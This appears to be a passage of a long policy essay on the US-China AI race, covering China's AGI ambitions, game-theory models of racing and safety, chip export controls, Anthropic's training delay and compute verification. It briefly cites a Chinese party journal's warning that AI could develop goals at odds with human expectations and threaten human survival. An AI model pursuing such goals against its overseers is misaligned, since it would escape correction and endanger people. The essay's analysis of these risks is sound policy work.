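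Small forecasting errors matter more for China than they did for the Soviet Union. The CIA usually put the Soviet economy at no more than about 60 percent of America's, so the dispute was about how far behind it was. China's economy is close enough to America's in size that an error of one percentage point in forecasting long-run growth could change which economy a forecaster expects to be larger in 2050.

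The Soviet Union spent 14 to 16 percent of its GNP on its military from 1960 on, according to the CIA's later estimates. China spends about 2 percent, even counting off-budget items. The hope that an arms race would exhaust the rival had some basis with the Soviet Union but has much less with China.

Trade also affects how much outsiders can hurt a country by restricting exports to it. The CIA repeatedly found that embargoes would do little damage to the Soviet Union, because it bought so little from America and could usually find other suppliers. Chips were the main exception. In 1986 the agency estimated that the Soviets were 8 to 9 years behind in advanced chips and might have been 18 to 19 years behind without Western equipment, much of which they had acquired illegally. China also depends on foreign chipmaking machines, so controls can hurt it. But it can draw on a much larger electronics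 industry than the Soviet Union had to develop substitutes, and we can't tell from the Soviet record how long that will take.

Analysts of China face almost the same problems in converting currencies and valuing soldiers as analysts of the Soviet Union did. Commercial satellites have found China's new missile silos, but counting weapons still doesn't show what they are for. Satellites ended the argument over the number of Soviet missiles within months, yet experts argued about Soviet aims for decades afterwards.

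Forecasters of China are also likely to repeat the CIA's mistake of 1984, when it was right about growth but wrong about politics. An economist could correctly predict that China will grow 3 percent a year until 2040 without knowing who will govern it or what they will want.

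## How beliefs about China shape an AI race

American arguments about AI policy often depend on beliefs about China. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) writes that when he talks to people about AI safety, he often hears that America can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. The race is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at almost all intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them.

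Spelled out, the argument for racing has four premises:

1. China is trying to build the most powerful AI.
2. China is close behind the United States.
3. Whoever gets there first gains a lasting advantage.
4. Slowing down would hand that advantage to China.

Experts dispute both China's aims and how far it trails America in AI, although the two countries' public models now seem to be roughly 4 to 7 months apart. Whether the winner of an AI race would gain a lasting advantage depends mostly on the technology. It also depends on China, because an advantage lasts only if the loser can't copy the winning system, steal it or defend against it.

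Slowing American AI development gives China an advantage only if China keeps going at the same speed. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute tells Thompson that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers. If so, an American slowdown would also give those labs less to follow.

Some people favour racing for the sake of safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States give up part of it to make AI safe. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that his argument assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would spend its lead on safety. The lead may also be too short, since a country that is four to seven months ahead and spends six months on safety may have none left.

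### Whether Beijing is pursuing AGI

China's current five-year plan, published in March 2026, says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. It interprets the word "explore" as a hedge, perhaps because Beijing isn't convinced that scaling up today's models is the only way to reach AGI. A forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, notes that AGI gets less than half a sentence in the 140-page document.

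Most of the plan's passages on AI are about using it. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, many of them repeat almost word for word the AI Plus initiative, an August 2025 programme to spread AI through industry, science, consumption and government. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment tells Thompson that AI Plus is China's biggest AI policy of recent years, and that Xi Jinping sees AI as helping a huge number of industries.

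The fullest case on the other side is *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published in 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. It argues that China's government treats frontier research and wide use of AI as two halves of one strategy, so evidence of one doesn't count against the other. The city of Beijing and two national ministries have backed an institute for general AI since 2020. Shanghai launched an AGI programme in April 2025, the same month Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, to win the advantage in AI.

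The institute and the Shanghai programme are good evidence that parts of the Chinese state fund AGI research. Some of the other evidence is weaker. The Jamestown Foundation also counts as evidence a competition in Inner Mongolia that drew more than 120 companies, and it treats the AI Plus targets for software agents as a form of "applied AGI". If every ambitious use of AI counts as AGI, almost any government with an AI policy is pursuing it.

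Translation adds to the confusion, because the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian thinks the term could safely be read as general-purpose AI in 2017 but no longer can be, because the new plan lists general-purpose models separately.

Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, concludes that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". Interest in AGI comes mostly from scientists, who present their work in the language of official policy to win support. Some have gained access to top leaders. Zheng Nanning, who thinks AGI must be able to act in the physical world, briefed the Politburo at the April 2025 session.

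### What Chinese companies say and spend

Chinese companies are more explicit than their government about pursuing AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Moonshot says it is aiming for AGI, according to Chorzempa, who thinks Chinese firms are more serious about it than most people believe. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

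DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, appears to be serious about building AGI. According to a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, he committed the company to that goal. Fortune (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that could not confirm the transcript was real, but a source gave the South China Morning Post a similar account. Liang also put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into DeepSeek's first funding round, nearly half the total, to keep control of the company's direction. People had expected a state investment fund to lead the round, but it didn't, so DeepSeek's pursuit of AGI looks more like Liang's own project than the state's.

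Companies can also work towards AGI without talking about it. Qian describes a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai whose AI system feeds its own experience back into training and found over 100 new network designs in two days. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Americans would call this the beginning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, but neither organisation used the term.

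Sceptics give more weight to priorities and money. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025), by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, calls the story of a race to AGI powerful but misleading. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that a few companies talk about AGI, but policymakers and the industry as a whole care more about efficient models, wide adoption and robots. Osaji's *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (2026) adds that China wants to win influence abroad with cheap models that anyone can download. VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026) stresses that officials want AI they can monitor and steer throughout the economy.

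China spends far less on AI than the United States. DeepSeek's first round raised $7 billion, while Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts spending by the largest American cloud companies at $650 billion. But low spending doesn't clearly show what China is aiming for, because it can't buy the best chips and makes less than 5 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia. A government that wanted AGI badly and couldn't get the chips might also emphasise robots and efficiency. Qian suspects that the shortage has shaped what Chinese scientists believe about AGI as well as what they do.

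Much of this dispute arises because one camp is describing companies and research institutes while the other is describing national priorities. Several leading Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, and the state funds some of the research, but there is no public sign of a national crash programme.

That should reassure Americans only up to a point. If a Chinese company built AGI, Beijing could take control of it even without having planned to, and Beijing can change its mind. In November 2026 the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs notes that the article doesn't call for slowing down and may be only the journal's view. Still, it shows that people close to the leadership are thinking about AI far more powerful than today's.

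### A model of two teams

Most game-theory work on how rivals would act in such a race starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

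A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0. If the rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model looks for an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither team would want to change alone. For two teams, the safety levels are as follows, and none can go above 1:

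- Neither team knows any capability, even its own: s = µ ÷ 2e
- Each team knows only its own capability, x: s = x ÷ (e + 1)
- Both teams know both capabilities: the winner's s = gap in capability ÷ e

The first formula comes from comparing what a team gains and loses by cutting safety by a small amount, d. The cut raises the team's chance of winning by d ÷ µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds d to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ ÷ 2e.

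Suppose enmity is 1 and µ is 2. The table compares a close race with a lopsided one.

| Capabilities | Risk of disaster if each team knows only its own | Risk if both teams know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 1.7 | 10% | 90% |
| 1.2 and 0.2 | 40% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 33% | 42% |

In the close race, a strong team that doesn't know its rival's capability assumes it is probably ahead and takes precautions. If it learns that the rival is only 0.1 behind, it has to drop almost all of them to stay in front. In the lopsided race, the leader learns that it can be completely safe and still win. On average, the added risk from close races outweighs the reduced risk from lopsided ones, so knowing the rival's capability makes this race more dangerous. If neither team knew even its own capability, both would choose full safety and there would be no risk.

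Knowing more about a rival's capability can lower the risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, the average risk is 56 percent when teams know only their own capability and 42 percent when they also know each other's.

If the model is right, news that a Chinese AI system has almost caught up is dangerous even when it is true, because it would give an American company that had thought it was a year ahead a reason to skip planned tests.

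### What changes when luck matters

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins, even if it leads by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this. In their model,

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The lead is the difference in scores, and m is called decisiveness. A team with a lead of 0.1 wins 62 percent of the time if m is 5, and 88 percent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100 percent and the model approaches the older one.

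Like Armstrong and colleagues, they find that complete ignorance is the safest condition. It is never more dangerous than private knowledge, where each competitor knows only its own capability. But whether private or public knowledge is more dangerous depends on decisiveness (m). In their main example, public knowledge is more dangerous when m is above 6, and private knowledge is more dangerous when m is below 6.

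The two papers therefore disagree only because of the older model's assumption about luck. When the smallest lead decides the race, two close rivals who can see each other's progress will cut safety to the minimum. When luck matters more, the same cut improves a rival's chance of winning only slightly, so both become more careful. Rivals who can't see each other's progress respond less to this change. Much of the danger there comes from weak teams that don't know how far behind they are and take risks in races they will probably lose.

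Nobody knows how decisive a race to AGI would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that countries will see a race as decisive when they feel sure how to win it. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the Americans knew roughly how much they needed, and they spent far more and took more risks.

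Americans and Chinese may disagree today about how decisive the AI race is. Many researchers at American labs expect AI to rapidly and repeatedly improve its own software, which would make even a small lead very valuable. The Chinese scientists whom Qian describes mostly expect slower progress through robots and the physical world. But Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a country that doesn't see the race as decisive may still cut corners if it thinks its rival does.

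They also apply their model to history. The missile gap, which led the United States to build over 1,000 long-range missiles by 1965, fits their prediction that private information is dangerous when a country thinks it is losing. But they give only one example for each of their four combinations of information and gap, so the examples illustrate the model but do little to test it.

### When a pause is in a country's own interest

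In both of these models, a team's worst result is a disaster worth 0, which is no worse than losing when enmity is 1. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows disaster to be worse than losing. In its model, each of two countries either pauses work on superintelligence, which is perfectly safe, or races, which brings a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −C, so if C is 3, a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.

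Their measure of technological uncertainty, σ, is the reciprocal of decisiveness, m (σ = 1 ÷ m). The table shows how bad a catastrophe must be before a country does better to pause, assuming the two countries are evenly matched and a safe loss is worth 0.

| Technological uncertainty | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Low (σ = 0.1) | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
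| Higher (σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

Uncertainty makes pausing easier because it makes a country less likely to win by racing. When uncertainty is low, a country that puts the cost at 3 would pause only if it expected its rival to pause too, but when uncertainty is higher, it would pause whatever its rival did.

The results are less favorable to a pause when one country is ahead. Suppose the leader has an advantage of 0.2, uncertainty is low and the cost of catastrophe is 3. The leader would pause whatever the laggard did, but the laggard would race, because that would raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. If China is the laggard, this is the outcome that supporters of racing fear. The laggard would join the pause only if it put the cost of catastrophe above about 3.6, so a lot depends on how dangerous Beijing thinks superintelligence is.

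Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger, but most of their evidence is Western, such as American polls and open letters. The *Qiushi* article is more informative about China than any of this evidence. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their affiliation doesn't affect the algebra, but it is a reason to check the assumptions.

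The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in its equations someone always wins the race. A higher σ only makes it harder to predict who. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence would be a further reason not to take risks for it.

### When neither side knows who is ahead

In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues worry that racing could lead to war as well as to the kind of accident studied in the models. Governments can't count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and tests of what it can do are imprecise, so China and the United States could each believe that AI had given it the upper hand. Secret cyberattacks make this worse, since a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems.

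Countries have also started wars because they feared that a rival was about to pull far ahead. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that this would happen with AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking the data centres of a nuclear power would be extremely risky. But the researchers think war becomes more likely if one side can see that the other's AI is rapidly improving itself.

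Better information about China could therefore make war less likely but AI development less safe. If both governments knew exactly where they stood, they would be less likely to fight a war because each expected to win. But if they learned they were almost level, Armstrong and colleagues' model implies that they would cut corners on safety.

### Where the models are too simple

The models treat each country as one player, but China's leading AI companies have their own aims and money, and American companies race one another as well as China. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with an enmity of 1, a µ of 2 and public capabilities, the risk is 42 percent with two teams and 67 percent with five. If four of the five teams are American and the Chinese team drops out, the risk falls only to 61 percent. That figure is a little too high, because American companies presumably mind losing to each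 other less than losing to China. Even so, believing that China isn't racing would not remove most of the pressure on American companies.

The models also assume that the race has a finish line, and a race to AGI may not have one. Companies release better models every few months, and the loser can keep developing AI after somebody else has won. Emery-Xu and colleagues partly allow for this in a version of their model where the loser's precautions matter too. Both sides are less careful in that version, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

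In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe 43 games they ran in which people played governments and AI companies. Several teams often reached very powerful AI at about the same time. Companies told governments that they cared about safety and then often neglected it, and sometimes the losing side used force to stop the winner from using its AI. These findings are the organisers' recollections of a game designed around a race, so they show which outcomes are plausible but not how likely they are.

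The value of winning the race may not be fixed either. Sheehan doubts that superintelligence would give anyone a decisive advantage, and says nuclear experts find it very hard to believe that AI could wipe out a country's nuclear forces. If losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the first threshold in the table above falls from 1.6 to 0.8. China may also mainly want AI for its factories, in which case it would lose less by coming second than a government that expects the winner to rule the world.

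No one can measure the models' inputs, either. We don't know whether a six-month lag is a gap of 0.1 or 1, and the results depend heavily on the answer. Even the direction of an effect can change with the inputs. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also found that a larger gap raises the risk between bitter enemies and lowers it otherwise. The models are useful for finding out which beliefs matter, but not for estimating the probability of disaster.

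### How a belief in a race can make itself true

Beliefs about China matter most when each country would pause if it trusted the other to pause, and race if it didn't. In Roussel and colleagues' model, if the countries are evenly matched and uncertainty is low, this happens whenever the harm from a catastrophe is between 1.6 and 8.9. The table shows what a country can expect if the harm is 3.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
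|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| Race | 0.33 | −0.03 |

A country should race if it thinks the chance that its rival is racing is above 52 percent, and otherwise it should pause. A few alarming speeches could raise its estimate from 40 to 60 percent, which is enough to make it race. Its rival, seeing this, does best to race as well. The first country's belief then looks correct, even though that belief started the race. Each country ends up with a payoff of −0.03 when it could have had 0.50.

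This is another example of the security dilemma. A decision to race is especially easy to misread because outsiders have to infer it from speeches, spending and job titles. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay on AI strategy, makes the general point that what one side considers reasonable hedging looks like aggression to the other.

China has plenty of American statements to read. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, to reach AGI first. President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. An analyst in Beijing who studies these documents has much stronger evidence that America is racing than an analyst in Washington can find in half a sentence of a five-year plan. (The evidence isn't all one way, since Washington has also let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to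 China.)

Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, says that people linked to the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Some of them work for technology companies that want less regulation. They may still be right, but their claims need checking against evidence from China. Thompson found that many people who rely on the argument that China is racing say they are not experts on China.

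It is hard to tell whether the belief that China is racing towards AGI is already becoming self-fulfilling. In September 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that China did not appear to be racing. Since then China's five-year plan has mentioned AGI, and Chinese companies have begun to talk openly about AI that improves itself. American talk of a race may have encouraged this, but so may DeepSeek's success or AI's much better coding, which Chinese companies would probably have noticed whatever Americans said.

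Trusting China too much is also risky. In the table, a country whose rival races does worse by pausing than by racing, and the difference is almost as large as the loss from racing when the rival would have paused. This is why the threshold is so close to one half. In November 2026 Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" for AI. Such a statement can lower each side's estimate of the probability that the other is racing, but neither government has published details that would let the other check.

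A race may also outlast the belief that started it. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to look into atomic weapons, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. By the time the Americans learned that Germany would fail, the Manhattan Project had its own money, staff and momentum, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that it kept taking unnecessary risks.

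## How to plan for AI without a reliable forecast of China

American officials can't tell whether China is four months or a year behind in AI, or whether it is racing at all. They still have to decide how many chips to sell China and how fast American companies may develop AI. Planners have methods for making such choices without a good forecast, though each has weaknesses.

### Comparing long-run strengths

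Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from 1973 to 2015, thought planners spent too much effort predicting Soviet forces and too little comparing them with American ones. In a net assessment, analysts lay out both sides' strengths, weaknesses, habits and long-run trends, then look for areas where one side can make the other spend heavily for little gain. American bombers were a favourite example, because the Soviet Union had an enormous border to defend against them and couldn't spend the same money on offensive forces.

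A net assessment of AI would start from differences that change slowly. The United States has far more computing power and private money. China generates more than twice as much electricity, has more factories that could use AI, and gives away good models. An analyst would then work out how these differences affect each other. For example, free Chinese models limit what American companies can charge, which leaves those companies less money for chips.

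Net assessment still needs estimates. Marshall argued for years that the CIA overestimated the Soviet economy, and he was closer to the truth than the agency, but others can't easily repeat that kind of judgement. His office kept most of its work secret, so outsiders can't check how often it was right. Marshall also designed the method for contests, so it fits poorly with a risk such as losing control of an AI system, where both countries could lose.

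### Choosing a policy that works in many futures

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out another method, robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Instead of picking the likeliest future and planning for it, analysts test policies against many futures:

1. They list the possible policies and the uncertainties that could affect the results.
2. They use a computer model to work out how each policy does in thousands of futures.
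3. For each future, they calculate a policy's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best policy for that future.
4. They look for what the futures with the largest regrets have in common.
5. They change the policy to deal with those futures and run the model again.

Water agencies in the American West have used this method to plan for a changing climate. But China's government reacts to American policy, whereas rainfall doesn't respond to a new reservoir. The method also can't account for futures left out of the model, and somebody has to score outcomes as different as a lost market and a lost war on one scale.

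### Agreeing in advance when to change course

A signpost is an observable event that planners choose in advance as a reason to change their plan. London's flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, ties the timing of major works to the measured rise in sea level, so engineers don't need to know today how high the sea will be in 2100.

Vague signposts work badly. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that America pause AI research and development and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. America would resume only if the talks failed and Beijing seemed "determined to race to superintelligence come what may", and then as slowly as it could without losing. Officials who wanted to resume could find that determination in almost any speech. A deadline for agreeing on inspections would be less open to interpretation.

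Signposts can also come too late. The UK AI Security Institute published its test of Kimi K3.1 Pro more than five weeks after Moonshot released the model, which is a long delay when the whole gap is about 4 to 7 months.

### A small regret table

The table applies regret to three American policies. The payoffs are invented, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the regrets are in brackets. "Negotiate limits" means keeping most of the current pace while offering China limits that each side can check.

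| Policy | China close and racing | China far behind and racing | China not racing | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 40 (0) | 50 (30) | 50 (40) | 40 |
| Slow down alone | 10 (30) | 80 (0) | 90 (0) | 30 |
| Negotiate limits | 35 (5) | 65 (15) | 75 (15) | 15 |

Racing never scores above 50 because a rushed system could go wrong whoever builds it. Slowing down unilaterally works well unless China is close enough to take the lead. Negotiating has the smallest worst-case regret, although it isn't the best policy in any column, so it suits a planner who has no idea which column is correct.

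A planner who can put probabilities on the columns may choose differently. If the chance that China is both close and racing is below 37.5 percent, slowing down alone has the highest expected payoff. Negotiating is best between 37.5 percent and about 75 or 80 percent, and racing is best above that. How the remaining probability divides between the other two columns hardly matters. If tests showed that China was far behind and would stay there, Washington could therefore make this choice without knowing what Beijing intends.

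Suppose the planner starts with a 50 percent chance that China is close and racing and a 25 percent chance of each of the other two cases. Negotiating then has an expected payoff of 52.5. Learning for certain whether China is close and racing would raise the expected payoff to 62.5, because the planner could race if it was and slow down if it wasn't. Learning which of the other two cases was true would not raise the payoff further.

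Better estimates of two of the payoffs could also change the choice. One is the payoff of 10 for slowing down alone when China is close. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal. If that raised the payoff from 10 to 30, slowing down alone would be the best choice up to a probability of 75 percent. The essay *America First* similarly argues that America needs to coordinate with China only if China could otherwise overtake it.

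The other is the 35 for negotiating when China is close and racing, which is low because China might cheat. If inspectors could catch cheating well enough to raise that number to 55, negotiating would beat racing in every column.

The table also treats China's behaviour as fixed, although an American race would make a Chinese one more likely.

### Whether to sell China chips

American policy on chip exports was tightening in late 2026 but still allowed some sales. Since January the Commerce Department has reviewed applications to sell Nvidia's H200, a powerful older chip, case by case instead of refusing them by default. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that by 11 May the department had approved 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million.

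An H200 does about as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so the approved chips would have roughly matched Huawei's expected 2026 output, which Epoch AI estimates at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s. A few licensing decisions in Washington can affect China's supply of computing power as much as a year of progress in its factories.

Actual sales were probably much smaller. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips.

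American officials are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, diverted chips to China. A new rule requires chip exporters and data centres to check who ultimately owns their customers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

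Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that no further restrictions were needed, but Congress seems to disagree. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders plan to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One would bar sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. None had become law by early December.

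The main arguments about these controls depend on different beliefs about China.

| Argument | What has to be true about China |
|---|---|
| For: controls keep Chinese AI behind | Its developers lack chips more than talent or ideas |
| For: controls limit how much AI China can run | It would use extra capacity in ways that threaten America |
| Against: controls speed up Chinese chipmaking | It can replace foreign machines before the most powerful AI arrives |
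| Against: sales of older chips keep China dependent | Its companies would keep buying them, and Beijing would let them |
| Against: controls make an agreement harder | Beijing would accept limits on AI if relations were better |

Chhabra (2025) made the first argument in Senate testimony for Anthropic, calling access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it gains from export controls, just as Nvidia gains from selling chips to China. The evidence for this argument is mixed, since Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier with only a few percent of the computing power that Nvidia produces. The second argument is stronger, because China's chip shortage clearly limits how many copies of a model it can run, and that limit will matter more if AI does a growing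 share of AI research.

The argument about Chinese chipmaking is mostly about timing. Export controls look much better to someone who expects the most powerful AI before 2030, when China will still be short of advanced chips, than to someone who expects it around 2040, when China may have its own advanced lithography machines.

Selling older chips to keep China dependent is harder to defend. Chinese companies want them, but the government has spent two decades and a great deal of money trying to end the country's reliance on foreign chips.

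Controls have not prevented talks. Beijing denounced the bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), but it agreed to an AI dialogue two months later. Nobody can say whether it would have agreed to more without the controls.

A planner without a reliable forecast of China could keep the tightest controls on chipmaking machines, which take China longest to replace, and offer future licences for older chips in exchange for inspections. Chips that China has already received give America little bargaining power, because it can't take them back.

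### What a six-week delay costs

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

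A six-week delay is between a fifth and a third of the 4 to 7 months by which Chinese public models trail. But it probably shortens that lead by much less than six weeks, because Anthropic's other research continues. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The next table compares this with stronger measures. The figures for waiting periods come from the same post by Lifland. During a waiting period, a company can't use a new frontier model for its own AI research. The figure for a cap on the computing power companies use to improve AI comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

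| Measure | Estimated delay | Share of a 4-to-7-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days, to dangerous capabilities | 1 to 2% |
| 14-day waiting period, which Anthropic is trying | about 4 weeks, to AI that can do nearly all office work | 13 to 23% |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period, which Amodei proposes | 3.5 to 5 months, to the same point | 50 to 125% |
| 15 percent cap on computing power for improving AI | about a year, to very rapid self-improvement | 170 to 300% |

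These estimates all come from one group and use different milestones, so the comparison is rough. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and got similar results. They explain that waiting periods have a limited effect because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Anthropic's delay therefore gives China very little, whatever China is doing. It could even protect America's lead, since a thief who copied the weights could erase months of it at once. If a theft would erase a six-month lead and the delay shortens that lead by three days, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of theft by about 2 percentage points. If the delay shortens the lead by six weeks, it has to lower the chance by 23 points.

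Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay changed Anthropic's plans. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a training run and would have turned to other work anyway.

Stronger measures depend much more on China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the right choices can make AI's risks very small, but that stopping or pausing development is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks reducing the risks that far would take many years, and that America therefore probably needs an agreement with China. Better estimates of China's lag won't settle this disagreement, because if making AI safe takes years, a lead of either four or seven months is too short.

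### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November they agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*).

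Accounts of the November 2026 talks in Shenzhen differ. President Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement from the talks included this.

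If Bessent is right, the two governments have extended their 2024 agreement from nuclear weapons to all military uses of AI. If China's wording is complete, they may have agreed on little more than a principle. A planner shouldn't rely on Bessent's version until both governments put it in writing.

A channel for communicating about AI incidents is useful even without a treaty. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists crisis hotlines and incident sharing among measures that can reduce misunderstandings between rivals. Governments can start such measures small and drop them easily, which makes them easier to agree on but also less reliable. A hotline helps if an AI system causes damage that looks like an attack, but it doesn't show whether either side is racing to develop AI.

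### What inspectors could find out

Inspectors could learn a good deal about computing power. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 150 megawatts of electricity, which is hard to hide from satellites and power companies. It performs about 3 × 10²⁶ calculations in 90 days at 40 percent of its top speed. A secret site with 10,000 of the same chips would need 900 days to do as much. But if better methods cut the calculations needed by two-thirds, the secret site could finish in 300 days, so the limits would have to get stricter over time.

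Counting chips is harder. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output ranged from 200,000 to 805,000 chips. Even if each chip has only half the performance of an H100, the difference between those estimates is equivalent to three clusters of 100,000 H100s. Inspectors would therefore need access to factory records as well as data centres.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder still. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and that the developer give inspectors a record of the whole run. Inspectors would repeat small parts of the training and check that the results matched the snapshots. The method could reveal an undeclared training run on chips the inspectors knew about, but not on chips they had never found.

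As a simpler step, Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power between customers, safety work and improving AI, and that an independent auditor check the figures. Such an audit could have shown whether Anthropic's delay changed anything. It wouldn't reveal a new training method, because testing one may take little computing power.

Bucknall and colleagues think verification research is suitable for cooperation between rivals. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear tests at each other's sites, which helped both governments trust later limits. Other joint work is riskier, because testing whether a model can help build biological or nuclear weapons can expose secrets, and some safety techniques also make models more capable.

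Distrust of motives is another obstacle. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that a pause of the kind Anthropic has discussed would need verification and the participation of both countries. But it describes the proposal as part of the company's broader strategy, which includes defence work and lobbying.

### Learning more without being fooled

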